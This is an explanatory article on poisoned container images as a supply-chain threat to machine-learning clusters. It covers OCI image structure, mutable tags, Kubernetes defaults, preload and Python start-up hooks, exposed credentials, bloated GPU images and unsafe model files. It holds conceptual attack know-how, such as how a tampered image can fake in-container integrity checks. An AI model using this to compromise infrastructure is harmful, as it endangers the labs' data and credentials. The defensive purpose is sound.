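# Poisoned container images as a threat to machine-learning training and serving

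## What is a container image, and how does it reach a machine-learning cluster?

A container is a group of processes that share a machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, but have their own file system, process list and network. A container image is the set of files and start-up settings from which a container starts. Machine-learning teams depend on images because a training job needs matching versions of the libraries for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, a framework such as PyTorch, and dozens of Python packages. Instead of installing this software by hand on several hundred machines, the team builds an image once and uploads it to a registry, a server that stores and distributes images. Each machine in the cluster then downloads a copy. Docker Hub is the best-known public registry.

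A poisoned image contains code that someone added to harm whoever runs it. The image supplies the programs that the job runs, so the malicious code starts with the job's access to data, credentials and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The attacker often doesn't need a software flaw, because the code can get in through the ordinary routine of building, naming and downloading images.

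### What an image holds

The container image format is an open standard. The Open Container Initiative, which Docker, CoreOS and other companies launched in June 2015 under the Linux Foundation, maintains one specification for images, another for distributing them through registries, and a third for the runtimes that start containers. Its *OCI Image Configuration* describes an image as "an ordered collection of root filesystem changes and the corresponding execution parameters".

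Each layer is an archive of file-system changes, which add, change or delete files relative to the layer beneath it. The software that unpacks the image applies the layers in order, starting from an empty directory. The order matters for security because a later layer can overwrite a file from an earlier one. For example, one layer can install a working Python interpreter and a later layer can replace it with a different program at the same path.

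The execution parameters are stored in the configuration, a short file in JSON, a structured text format. They include the start command, the environment variables (named settings that programs read as they run), the user account and the working directory. These are defaults, so whoever launches the container can replace the command or the user and can add environment variables. The configuration also lists a hash of every layer and may include a history of the commands that produced the layers. Whoever built the image supplies that history, and nothing in the format guarantees that it matches the layers' contents, so a defender should treat it as an unverified claim.

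A third file, the manifest, holds the image together. Under the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Manifest Specification*, it lists the configuration and each layer by size and digest, with the base layer first. A digest is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of a file. For content C and hash function H, the calculation is:

digest(C) = name of the algorithm + ":" + encoded form of H(C)

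With SHA-256, the usual algorithm, the result is "sha256:" followed by 64 hexadecimal characters. The Open Container Initiative chose SHA-256 partly because finding two different files with the same hash should be infeasible in practice, a property called collision resistance.

Because the manifest contains digests, a change anywhere in the image also changes the manifest's own digest. Changing one byte in a layer, for example, gives that layer a new digest, which alters the manifest. An engineer who refers to an image "by digest" normally means the manifest's digest, which fixes every file and default setting in the image. An image for several processor types also has an index, a higher-level list of manifests, so two machines with different processors can legitimately pull different manifests under the same name.

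### From build file to GPU node

Take an invented lab, "examplelab", that wants to train a model with PyTorch. One of its engineers writes a build file:

```
FROM examplevendor/pytorch-gpu:2.9
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
COPY train.py /app/train.py
USER trainer
ENTRYPOINT ["python", "/app/train.py"]
```

The first line names the base image, an existing image whose layers become the bottom layers of the new one. The second line installs the Python packages listed in a text file. The remaining lines copy in the training script and set the user and the start command.

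The engineer chose very little of what is in the image. The vendor chose the operating system files, the GPU libraries and the copy of PyTorch, which make up nearly all of the bytes. Python package developers chose most of the rest, and wherever the text file names a package without an exact version, the build installs a recent compatible release from the package index on the day it runs. The build tool checks that the base layers match the base image's manifest, but it cannot check whether the vendor or the package developers deserve the lab's trust.

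The layers of one base image can end up in many widely downloaded images. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, reconstructed which Docker Hub images share layers. Alpine, a small Linux system widely used as a base, had 11.8 billion downloads, and images built on its layers had roughly 71 billion more.

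The lab's build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into published images, next pushes (uploads) the image. It sends the layers and configuration first and the manifest last, under the tag "2.4". A tag is a readable label that points to a manifest. Anyone who holds the lab's publisher credential, a password or token that permits uploads under its name, can do the same. The Open Container Initiative's distribution specification requires the uploader to declare a digest for each layer, and the digest must match the bytes. This requirement catches corrupted uploads, but the protocol has no step that checks what the files do.

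To start the job, the engineer submits a job file to Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns containers to the machines of a cluster. The job file names the image as "examplelab/train:2.4". According to Kubernetes' documentation page *Images*, the system uses Docker's public registry by default if the name has no registry address, and the tag "latest" if it has neither a tag nor a digest. The engineer therefore specifies only a name, and by default no one checks that it still refers to the image the lab tested.

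On the GPU node (a machine in the cluster with GPUs), a Kubernetes agent called the kubelet asks a container runtime to pull, or download, the image. The runtime looks up the tag, gets a manifest, downloads any layers the node lacks and compares each with its digest in the manifest. If the job file had given a digest, the runtime could also compare the manifest itself with a value the lab had chosen beforehand. With only a tag, the runtime has no such value, and because the registry supplies both the manifest and the layers, the check shows only that they agree with each other. The distribution specification describes nearly this case under "Content Verification": an untrusted registry answers a request for a tag, and the client checks the layers against the manifest it received. A registry, or an intruder with write access to it, can pass that check with any image whose manifest lists the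 right hashes.

In the last step, the runtime unpacks the layers into a directory, combines the image's default settings with any replacements from the job file, creates the container and launches the start command. The Open Container Initiative's *Glossary* defines a container as "an environment for executing processes with configurable isolation and resource limitations", so the people who run the cluster and write the job file decide which datasets, credentials and GPUs the container can reach. By default nobody inspects the image's contents at this step either, and once the container starts, its code can use whatever the job can use. Signatures and provenance records make it possible to check who approved an image and how it was built, but the cluster's operators have to turn these checks on.

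### One tag, two digests

Suppose the lab pushes its image on Monday, and on Thursday somebody pushes a different one under the same tag.

| Day | Name in the job file | Digest behind the name (invented, shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | examplelab/train:2.4 | sha256:1c7e…40ab |
| Thursday | examplelab/train:2.4 | sha256:9d02…f3c6 |

The job file is identical on both days. An engineer may have reused the tag after fixing a bug, which is common, or an intruder with the publisher credential may have reused it. The cluster handles both cases the same way.

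The image each node then runs depends on the job's pull policy, a setting many users never touch. If the job file doesn't specify one, Kubernetes chooses it based on the form of the image name. For "latest" or no tag, the node contacts the registry every time a container starts. For any other tag, or for a digest, it downloads the image only if it doesn't already have a copy. So if the training job runs on eight nodes and five still have Monday's image, those five run the old code while the other three download Thursday's. Under "latest", all eight would have switched to Thursday's image the next time their containers started.

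Neither default pull policy is safe against a poisoned push. The policy for "latest" spreads the new image quickly. The other policy spreads it unevenly, and a node that has already downloaded the poisoned copy can keep starting it after the lab moves the tag back to a clean image. The Kubernetes documentation advises against "latest" in production and suggests a meaningful version tag, a digest, or both. A version tag helps people keep track of releases, but its owner can move it as easily as "latest", whereas a digest always identifies the same image. If the job file gives both, Kubernetes uses only the digest for the pull, so the tag only informs human readers and may be out of date.

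An image pinned by its digest can still be poisoned. If the lab had copied the digest of Thursday's image into its job file, every node would have run the poisoned code.

### Poisoned, vulnerable, or something else

A vulnerable image contains software with accidental flaws, as almost every image does. Kapelinski and colleagues crawled 12.7 million Docker Hub repositories (named collections of images) and scanned the 52,895 images with the widest reach, from repositories that account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads. They found at least one known vulnerability in 96.3% of the images and a critical one in 93.4%. Those figures reflect old and unpatched software and are not evidence of malicious intent.

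Poisoned images are much rarer in the surveys. Kapelinski and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Liu and others that examined 2.2 million images and found 42 malicious ones, or about one in 53,000. I would not put much weight on that ratio because it rests on a single detection tool, which finds only what it can recognize. The ratio does show that the two problems differ greatly in scale.

That ratio is weak evidence because it comes from a single detection tool that finds only what it can recognize, but one of the two problems is clearly much larger than the other.

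Vulnerable and poisoned images also call for different responses. An attacker still has to reach and exploit the flaw in a vulnerable image, and the defender can fix it with an update. A poisoned image needs no further attack once someone runs it, so the team has to discard it and assume that its code has already used any credentials it could find.

Poisoned datasets and tampered weights files differ from poisoned container images in that neither requires the attacker's code to run on the cluster. To poison a dataset, the attacker alters training examples or their labels. The lab's code still runs as its engineers wrote it, and the harm appears in what the model learns. To tamper with a weights file, the attacker changes the learned numbers of a finished model.

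Some formats for saved models can hold executable code that runs when a program loads the file, so malicious code can arrive without a poisoned image. Teams also sometimes store a model's weights inside an image, so anyone who can replace the image can replace the model. TrendAI's *Silent Sabotage*, which concerns this second case, reports more than 8,000 exposed container registries, 70% of them with overly permissive access controls.

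### The threat in MITRE's two catalogues

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains two public catalogues of attack techniques, ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI systems. Security teams use these catalogues as a common vocabulary.

MITRE's *User Execution* (2021) includes the ATT&CK entry "Malicious Image", which covers cloud providers' virtual-machine images as well as container images. The entry describes an attacker who uploads a backdoored image to a public repository, perhaps under a name that resembles a legitimate one, and a user who downloads and runs it. MITRE files this under "Execution", the stage at which an attacker gets code to run, and notes that it bypasses the techniques attackers otherwise need to gain a first foothold. The entry's real-world example is the group TeamTNT, which relied on users to download and run malicious Docker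 images.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) lists "Container Registry" under "AI Supply Chain Compromise". In this attack, the attacker pushes a manipulated image to the victim's registry over an existing name or tag, and users and automated pipelines pull it. This is a hostile version of the Thursday row in the table above. Poisoned data and tampered models have separate entries, "Data" and "Model", although MITRE notes that a compromised image may also contain a manipulated model.

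The ATT&CK entry mainly concerns images from unknown publishers, and the ATLAS entry concerns images whose contents have changed under a familiar name. Neither fits well when malicious code enters a trusted publisher's image during the build. The closest match for that case is probably another ATLAS entry, "AI Software", which covers compromised packages and their dependencies.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as having worked in research, "Demonstrated" as having worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "Realized" as having been used by an attacker in a real incident. In version 2026.07, MITRE rates "Data", "Model" and "AI Software" as "Realized" but "Container Registry" only as "Demonstrated". Criminals have used malicious images against ordinary systems, as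 the TeamTNT example shows, but the "Container Registry" rating applies to the narrower act of overwriting an image in an AI team's own registry. Trend Micro, a security company, contributed what it describes as the first ATLAS case study of a cloud and container-based attack path against AI infrastructure.

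## Why does a malicious image control every process in its container?

A container's processes run programs supplied by its image, so someone who has poisoned the image starts with more control than an intruder who breaks into a running server through a software flaw. That intruder usually gets one process and has to extend their access from there.

### The argument

The claim that control of the image amounts to control of the processes has three premises:

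1. The container's first process runs a program from the image, and so does nearly every process that starts after it.
2. Each process takes its supporting code from the image too. This includes the loader that prepares a program to run, the shared libraries (files of code that many programs use) and, for Python programs, the interpreter.
3. Any check that someone runs inside the container is itself one of these processes.

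If all three hold, whoever controls the whole image can decide what each process does and what each check reports. The kernel and the cluster's settings still determine which files, devices and network addresses the processes can reach.

A job file can replace the image's start command and still run a program from the image. Kubernetes' *Define a Command and Arguments for a Container* gives an example in which the job file tells a container made from the Debian Linux image to run "printenv", a small program that prints environment variables. The job file supplies only the program's name, and the program itself comes from the image, so a poisoned copy of the image could hold anything under that name. If a job file sets arguments but no command, the image's own start command still runs. An engineer who opens a shell in a running container to inspect it is also using the image's shell.

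The second premise has exceptions, but the image still controls how code from outside it runs. GPU containers usually get NVIDIA's driver libraries from the host through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, host software that gives containers access to the GPUs. Many labs also keep their training scripts on shared storage, so examplelab, the invented lab from earlier, could run a `train.py` that was never in the image. The image's loader loads the driver libraries, and the image's interpreter reads the script. A tampered interpreter can run the reviewed script with one step altered and leave the file on disk unchanged.

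A statically linked program is the best candidate for a tool that is independent of the image, because it contains its own libraries and needs no loader, provided the operators bring it in from outside. It may still read its settings and the certificate store from the image. The certificate store lists the authorities that programs trust when they check a server's identity. If an attacker has added an authority to this list and can redirect the container's traffic, programs that use the list will accept a fake storage server as genuine. The image's default environment variables can cause similar trouble by pointing programs to a different library directory or certificate file.

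The third premise matters most to a defender. An examplelab engineer who suspects the image might open a shell in the container and hash the Python interpreter to compare it with a known good value. But the shell, the hashing program and the libraries they use all came from the suspect image, and a malicious version of any of them could report the expected hash. The engineer would get a more reliable result by unpacking the layers on a clean machine, without starting the image, and computing the hash there.

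The argument assumes that the attacker controls the whole image, but many attackers control less. If an attacker slips one malicious package into a build, its code runs only when certain programs start, and the other processes behave normally at first. This is often enough in practice, because code that runs as the job's user can read any data and credentials that user can read and change any file that user can write to.

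### Code that runs before the training script

Several ordinary features of Linux and Python, all with legitimate uses, run other code before `train.py` starts. A lab that reviews only `train.py`, even every line of it, misses that earlier code.

The start command is the most visible way for a malicious image to run an attacker's code. Many images start with a short shell script that prepares settings and launches the main program. Anything an attacker adds to that script runs before the training code. A job file with its own start command skips the script, but it doesn't block the other ways the image can run malicious code.

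The loader gives a malicious image another way to control processes. According to the Linux manual page *ld.so(8)*, the loader finds and loads the shared libraries a program needs, prepares the program and then runs it. It can also preload a library, loading it before all the others so that its functions replace functions of the same name elsewhere. When a program then tries to open a file, for example, a preloaded function can handle the request first.

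The image can set a default environment variable that requests a preload. A system-wide configuration file can do the same for every program that uses the loader and starts from the container's file system. According to the manual page, the system-wide file is usually undesirable and is typically used only for emergency repairs, so a defender who finds one in a machine-learning image has reason to ask who put it there and why.

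Python has its own start-up files. When the interpreter starts, it automatically imports a module named `site`, which looks for configuration files in the directories that hold installed packages, according to Python's *site* documentation. Files ending in `.pth` mainly list extra directories to search for packages, but each time Python starts, it also executes any line in them that begins with "import", even if the program never uses the package that installed the file. In 2026, the attackers who compromised LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, used a `.pth` file. After processing the `.pth` files, Python tries to import a module named `sitecustomize`, which system administrators use for local adjustments.

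Python's developers are restricting how `.pth` files can run code. Warsaw (2026) proposed the change in *PEP 829*, noting that recent supply-chain attacks had used these files to run code. Python 3.15 discourages "import" lines in `.pth` files and introduces separate `.start` files that name functions to call at start-up. Python 3.18 will ignore the "import" lines. Warsaw argues that named functions are easier to audit and that a directory listing will show where start-up code comes from, but concedes that a malicious package can still run code at start-up.

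The change protects better against a poisoned package than against an attacker who controls the whole image, since that attacker also chooses the Python version. The `-S` option, which starts Python without the `site` module, has a similar weakness because a tampered interpreter can ignore it. The option is also awkward for training jobs because it stops Python from adding the usual package directories to its search path, and PyTorch is normally installed in one of them.

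### What the container receives from outside

A well-built image contains no training data or passwords. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards agency, recommends keeping data in external storage so that it survives when a new version of the container replaces the old one. This is sound advice, but it means that the data and passwords arrive when the container starts, whichever image the lab uses.

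A container usually gets its data through mounts, which are directories from outside the container that the runtime attaches to its file system. A training job needs to read the dataset and write checkpoints (saved copies of the weights and training state), so any process with the job's permissions can do both.

In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes staged attacks by IBM's X-Force Red team on clients' training systems. On the cloud machines that run training code, environment variables frequently held credentials for other systems, such as data stores and experiment-tracking servers. The machines could also hold keys for outside services, proprietary training code and training data. Hawkins gives no counts, and the team got in by other means, such as altered project files, but code from a poisoned image would have access to the same variables.

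The cluster also adds its own credential to the container. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a node and a network address, and gives each pod an identity called a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, a pod gets a default account if its job file doesn't specify one, and the kubelet puts a token for that account in the container's file system unless someone has turned this off.

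The cluster's authorization policy determines what the token permits, which may be almost nothing of use to an attacker or may include reading other teams' secrets and starting new containers. The token stops working shortly after the cluster deletes the pod, which limits the value of a stolen copy. But the kubelet renews the token as it ages, so malicious code in a three-week training run has a valid token throughout. Many training jobs never contact the cluster's control interface, and the lab can turn off the token for those jobs with one line in the job file.

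The kubelet uses the registry password to pull private images and doesn't normally place it in the container. But the cluster stores the password as a secret alongside the job, so a service account with permission to read secrets can fetch it. If the password also permits uploads, the attacker can overwrite the lab's other images.

A malicious image can also send stolen data out of the container because, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod may open any outbound connection until an operator restricts it.

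### One image on 64 nodes

Suppose examplelab trains a model on 64 nodes with eight GPUs each and runs one container per node. PyTorch's launcher, torchrun, can start one worker process for each GPU. Lightning AI's *Run on an on-prem cluster (intermediate)* shows the same arrangement on a smaller scale, with eight workers on each of two nodes. For examplelab the count is:

64 containers × 8 workers per container = 512 worker processes

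The launcher in each container is a Python program too, so a malicious Python start-up file in the image would run at least 576 times as the job began. Helper processes that load data would add to that count. An attacker who relied on a software flaw would have to break into all 64 containers to reach the same processes.

The 512 workers mostly share the same data and permissions, so controlling all of them lets the attacker steal little more than controlling one would. The larger effect is that the attack becomes harder to diagnose. An engineer who suspects a faulty machine can compare its output with that of the others, but here every worker runs the same malicious code, so the comparison may show nothing unusual.

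Restarting a container doesn't remove the malicious code either. Chandramouli and colleagues point out that cluster software may automatically restart containers on new machines when the original machines fail. If node 17 breaks down, the replacement container starts from the same image and runs the same malicious code. The lab has to switch to a clean image and replace every credential the 64 containers could read.

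### Where the control ends

A malicious file does nothing until a process runs or loads it. The 2024 backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library, targeted a remote-login server, so it stayed dormant in containers that never started one. This protection is hard to rely on because few teams know which of an image's many thousands of files a job will use. A library that goes unused in one job may load in the next, or may load only when an error occurs.

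The image also does not directly control processes in other containers. If examplelab runs a monitoring tool in a second container in the same pod, that tool uses the programs and libraries from its own image. The separation is weaker if the two containers share a directory and the monitoring tool runs files from it, and it fails if the malicious code escapes to the host.

Checks that run outside the container remain useful. If the lab stores hashes of its dataset on a separate machine and compares them there, code in the container can't alter the stored data unnoticed. A read-only mount can prevent the alteration entirely. Neither measure stops the code from copying the data or from passing the model values that differ from those in the files. Similarly, hashing a finished checkpoint reveals later changes to the file, but not whether malicious code had tampered with the training process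 that wrote it.

The kernel is outside the image, so the limits it enforces hold unless the kernel has a flaw. The image's code can't restore a privilege that the operators have removed. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend listing the system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) that each container may and may not make. They would prohibit high-risk calls, such as those that load kernel modules or reboot the host.

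Software on the host can also monitor the container without using the image's programs. MITRE suggests looking for containers that launch unexpected tools or make unusual outbound connections soon after they start. Its examples of tools include bash and Python, but training containers routinely launch both, so unusual connections are probably the better signal for training jobs.

Blocking outbound traffic makes theft harder, but network policies can leave gaps. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a network policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it. Traffic between a pod and its own node always gets through. A policy that denies all outbound traffic also blocks DNS, the service that looks up addresses by name, so operators usually have to add an exception. Some training jobs use the node's network directly for speed, and the most common plugins don't apply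 pod-level rules to them. A tight policy is still worth having, but code can sabotage a training run without an outside connection.

### Non-root users and read-only file systems

Security guides commonly advise running containers as an ordinary user instead of root, the administrator account, and making the container's file system read-only. Both are good practice, but they don't solve the problem of a malicious image because they were designed mainly for cases where the image is clean and an intruder gets in later.

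Running the container as an ordinary user keeps an intruder from changing system files and makes some escapes to the host harder. But the training job runs under the same account, which must be able to read the dataset, use the credentials and write the checkpoints. Malicious code from the image therefore has that access too, without becoming root.

Running as an ordinary user doesn't disable the start-up routes either. The Linux loader restricts preloading in what *ld.so(8)* calls secure-execution mode, but that mode applies to special cases, such as programs that gain extra privileges when they start, and not to a Python process that simply runs as "trainer". In examplelab's setup, the line `USER trainer` is in the build file, so the user is one of the image's own defaults. A poisoned replacement can set it to root instead, unless the job file or a cluster rule requires an ordinary user.

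A read-only file system stops an intruder from installing or altering programs in the protected directories, but a poisoned image already contains the malicious files before the first process starts. The setting then prevents changes to those files too. The malicious code can still run in memory, read the mounted data and open network connections. At least one directory also has to stay writable so the job can save its checkpoints.

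Both settings are worth keeping because they limit what malicious code can do next. To protect the data and credentials themselves, the lab has to give the container fewer of them or decide whether to trust the image before starting it.

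## How do CUDA, frameworks and model code widen the exposure?

To decide whether to trust a GPU image, a lab needs to know who supplied the software in it. A small web server's image may contain software from just one Linux distributor and one software project. A GPU image adds gigabytes of compiled libraries and packages from many more publishers, and the container often downloads a model after it starts.

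### The parts of a GPU image

The image starts with the files of a Linux distribution. The libraries of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general-purpose programs on its GPUs, are added next, followed by a framework such as PyTorch. An image for running finished models usually also includes a serving engine, which loads a model and answers requests. The lab's own code comes last.

According to NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.06*, the company's June 2026 PyTorch image combines Ubuntu 24.04, CUDA 13.3.0, a development version of PyTorch 2.13 and TensorRT 11, a library for running trained models. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* shows that the April image also contained the data loader DALI, the linear-algebra library MAGMA and JupyterLab, a notebook program that many training jobs never use.

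vLLM, an open-source serving engine, has an official image on Docker Hub. vLLM's *Using Docker* explains how to run it or build it from source. Other companies publish their own builds.

The table below gives typical publishers and sizes. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) gives the cuDNN figure, and *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) gives the size of PyTorch's largest library. The sizes of complete images come from vLLM and from two registry pages, Chainguard's *pytorch* and Rancher's *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3*.

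| Part | Usual publisher | Form | Example size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Canonical (for Ubuntu) or another distributor | Compiled open-source packages | Tens of megabytes for a minimal base |
| CUDA libraries | NVIDIA | Compiled files, some of them closed-source | 1.55 GB for cuDNN, the neural-network library, in older images |
| Framework | The PyTorch project or a company that rebuilds PyTorch | Python files and compiled libraries | 841 MB for PyTorch's largest library; 2.88 GB for Chainguard's whole image |
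| Serving engine | The vLLM project or a company that rebuilds vLLM | Python files and compiled libraries | 5.7 GB for Rancher's whole image; 6.93 GB for vLLM's example build for Arm processors |
| Project code | The lab | Mostly readable Python | Usually very small |

The whole-image sizes aren't strictly comparable, because Chainguard's figure is for compressed layers and the others may not be. Measurements by Zhang and Ali-Eldin give a better idea of what a serving engine adds. To run the language model Llama 2, vLLM used 170 shared libraries totaling 3.9 GB, while Transformers, a more general model library from Hugging Face, used 98 totaling 2.9 GB.

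### Compiled libraries that few users can check

NVIDIA includes the complete PyTorch source code in its image, but that doesn't prove the compiled library in the same image was built from it. To check, an engineer would have to rebuild the library and compare it with the shipped copy, and the two can differ for innocent reasons such as a different compiler version.

Users can't do even that for cuDNN or for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, because both are closed-source. NVIDIA also hasn't published how library files store GPU code, so Zhang and Ali-Eldin had to work out the structure themselves, with help from one of NVIDIA's tools. GPU code made up 68% to 92% of PyTorch's four largest libraries.

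That share overstates the risk of credential theft. GPU code does arithmetic on data in memory and normally can't open a file or a network connection by itself, so a thief needs code that runs on the CPU. Malicious code could still hide among the large amount of CPU code in machine-learning libraries. When Zhang and Ali-Eldin trained a small image-recognition model with PyTorch, the libraries it used contained 557 MB of CPU code in about 616,000 functions.

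A well-staffed lab can realistically rebuild the open-source parts. vLLM's example build took about 25 minutes on an NVIDIA server with 66 parallel jobs. A lab that follows this example has one fewer publisher to trust, but it still depends on the PyTorch project's builder image and NVIDIA's compiled libraries.

### How much of the code a job uses

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 containers that trained, fine-tuned or served models with TensorFlow or PyTorch. They logged the system calls each job made, kept the files it had accessed and deleted the rest. Then they checked that the smaller container still worked. They defined the "bloat degree" as the share of the original size that they could remove:

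d = (original size − reduced size) / original size

A container that fine-tuned the language model BERT with PyTorch had a bloat degree of (8.52 GB − 1.74 GB) / 8.52 GB, or about 0.80. Thirteen of the 15 containers had a bloat degree above 0.5, and the lowest was 0.36.

Machine-learning containers have a similar proportion of unused material to ordinary containers, but a far greater amount because they are larger. An earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite found bloat degrees from 0.15 to 0.95 in ordinary containers, such as web servers and databases. The largest of those was just under 1 GB, whereas the machine-learning containers ranged from 4.5 to 15.1 GB.

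This method keeps a whole library even if the job uses only one function in it. Zhang and Ali-Eldin therefore built Negativa-ML, a tool that trims unused code within libraries. It intercepts the call a program makes to look up a GPU routine and records the routine's name. It then keeps the blocks of GPU code that contain the recorded routines and match the installed GPU, and overwrites the rest with zeros. Their earlier tool does the equivalent for CPU functions. In tests on ten workloads, covering four frameworks and more than 300 libraries, the trimmed libraries produced essentially the same outputs as the originals.

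Between 66% and 75% of the GPU code and between 46% and 72% of the CPU code was unnecessary for the job. For vLLM, the figures were 72% of GPU code and 68% of CPU code. In every workload, over 80% of the removed GPU blocks supported other GPU models, and one PyTorch library contained code for six GPU architectures. Publishers include this extra code so that one download works for everyone. vLLM builds for all GPU types by default, but a lab that compiles its own image can limit the build to the GPUs it owns.

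The measurements count any code that didn't run in the test as unused, including code that a job needs only when something goes wrong. They also depend heavily on the job. When Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared pairs of workloads in PyTorch's main GPU library, the routines both used were only 6% to 42% of those either used. A publisher with thousands of different customers can't trim an image to suit each of them.

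### Many independent publishers

Chainguard's *vllm-openai*, another build of the vLLM image, contains software from many projects. Its package list has 12 Python packages under the letter "a" alone, including a web client, a client for Anthropic's models and a library for rewriting Python code. It also has a video codec. An engineer who asks for vLLM probably doesn't think the lab has chosen to trust any of these.

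A company that publishes an image often can't fix a problem in one of these packages. Intel offers a vLLM image for its GPUs and warns that vLLM depends on diskcache, a small Python package with a reported security flaw that the package's developers had not fixed. That flaw is accidental, but a malicious release of diskcache could reach Intel's users the same way.

Large projects have many contributors too. PyTorch (2026) counted 2,723 commits (recorded code changes) from 432 contributors between versions 2.10 and 2.11. Most contributors can only propose changes for others to review, so the count overstates how many people could poison PyTorch. Fewer people and build systems can publish a finished package, and they matter more. Some frameworks also load extensions from outside developers, and *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that these run with the user's privileges.

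Chainguard advertises Python libraries that it has rebuilt from verified source code. Rebuilding protects users if an attacker uploads a malicious package that doesn't match the project's public source. It gives less protection if the attacker has changed the source, and customers also have to trust Chainguard's build system.

### Why teams take ready-made images and keep them

GPU software needs compatible versions of several components. The NVIDIA driver on the host must be new enough for the CUDA version in the image. PyTorch must be built for that CUDA version, and vLLM for that PyTorch version. According to vLLM's documentation, its CUDA 13 images normally need driver series 580 or newer. A compatibility mode allows two older series, but only on certain professional and data-centre GPUs.

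This mode works by setting an environment variable that points programs to a different library directory, so a defender can't treat every such setting as a sign of tampering.

The matching rules are looser in some places. The RAPIDS project, which develops GPU data-processing libraries, says its CUDA 12 images work with any driver from 525 onwards, and has started to publish one image tag per major CUDA version. Still, finding a working combination takes time, and vendors promote their images by promising that they have already found one. NVIDIA promises on its *PyTorch* registry page that "no other installation, compilation, or dependency management is required" once the host is ready. CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, recommends this image as a base for most applications. This concentrates trust, so a malicious change to one popular base image could reach many unconnected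 labs.

Vendors also discourage customers from changing the packages in their images. NVIDIA's image contains a constraints file that fixes the version of every Python package used to build it. Users can edit the file, but NVIDIA warns that it hasn't fully tested other versions. Alibaba Cloud's *training nv pytorch 25 10*, which describes an image with custom versions of PyTorch and the training library DeepSpeed, gives a stricter instruction: "Do not reinstall core packages." The advice is sensible, since reinstalling them would remove the vendor's optimizations, but it also means that a customer can't simply replace the vendor's PyTorch with a copy from the PyTorch project to rule out tampering.

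The coupling also slows security updates. Rancher's page for vLLM 0.13.0 lists a critical flaw in vLLM itself, which version 0.14.1 fixes. But upgrading a serving engine can mean upgrading PyTorch, then CUDA, and then the driver on every node. Alibaba Cloud's *inference-nv-pytorch 26.05* (2026) moved to vLLM 0.20.2 and PyTorch 2.11 and dropped CUDA 12.8, so customers whose drivers supported only CUDA 12 needed new drivers to use the new vLLM.

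Owners of old hardware have even fewer options. According to PyTorch's *Notice*, the project will stop publishing packages for CUDA 12.6 from version 2.15 and, along with them, drop support for three older generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Labs with those GPUs can stay on an old version or compile PyTorch themselves. Some will probably look for a build compiled by a stranger, and an attacker could exploit that demand by offering a poisoned image.

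A team that waits a month before installing a new release will often hear about a poisoned one in time to avoid it. During that month, however, the team remains exposed to accidental flaws that attackers already know about. A blanket rule to update quickly or slowly therefore addresses only one of these risks. A lab can partly reduce both by delaying routine releases and making exceptions for urgent security fixes.

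### Code that arrives after the container starts

In vLLM's example commands, the image contains the serving engine but not the model. The user names a model on the command line, and vLLM downloads it from Hugging Face. The image's digest doesn't cover this download, so two containers started from the same image a week apart can load different files if the model's owner has changed them in between.

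Downloading a model is riskier because the file can contain more than a list of numbers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compares how five popular frameworks and five model-sharing sites handle this risk. It mainly distinguishes files that contain only weights from files that can restore a complete model, including its structure and custom functions. The second kind is more convenient, but the loading program has to turn instructions from the file into working code.

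Many complete-model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can call functions specified in the file, so opening one from an attacker can run the attacker's code. PyTorch has a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, that accepts only numerical arrays and a few simple types. The user then has to get the code for the model's structure separately, and that code can also be malicious if it comes from the same untrusted source.

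When a program calls PyTorch Hub's loading function, PyTorch downloads a GitHub repository and runs the Python code in it that builds the model. Digregorio and colleagues found no automatic security scan or integrity check in this process. If a container in examplelab's cluster loads a model this way, the repository's owner can run code in that container even if the image is clean.

Some frameworks advertise safer ways to share complete models. The researchers examined two, Keras's "safe mode" and the Skops library, which both describe models in JSON instead of pickle. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious file run arbitrary code. In one, Keras accepted the name of almost any Python function as if it were part of a model. The developers fixed this by limiting names to a list of trusted modules. In another, Skops checked one field but used a different one to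 decide what to run. Keras also silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in its older format.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but the underlying problem is harder to remove because a format that can describe any model must be able to describe a great deal of code, whether it uses JSON or pickle. A member of Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". ONNX is safer because it restricts models to a fixed set of mathematical operations, although it suits running finished models better than training them.

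Safety labels on model-sharing sites are not fully reliable. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test files several weeks after the flaws had become public. The site marked two malicious Skops files as "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also marked harmless Keras files as "Unsafe" if they contained a certain type of custom layer. Such false alarms make it hard to interpret the totals that scanning companies publish, such as the 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues that Protect AI had reported on Hugging Face by April 2025. A smaller study cited by Digregorio and colleagues gives a more informative figure of 91 malicious models found on the site in three months.

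The wording of a setting can also give users a false sense of security. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners short loading scripts and asked how comfortable they would be running them. When Keras's safe mode was on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The change is large, but the sample is small and the researchers call it indicative.

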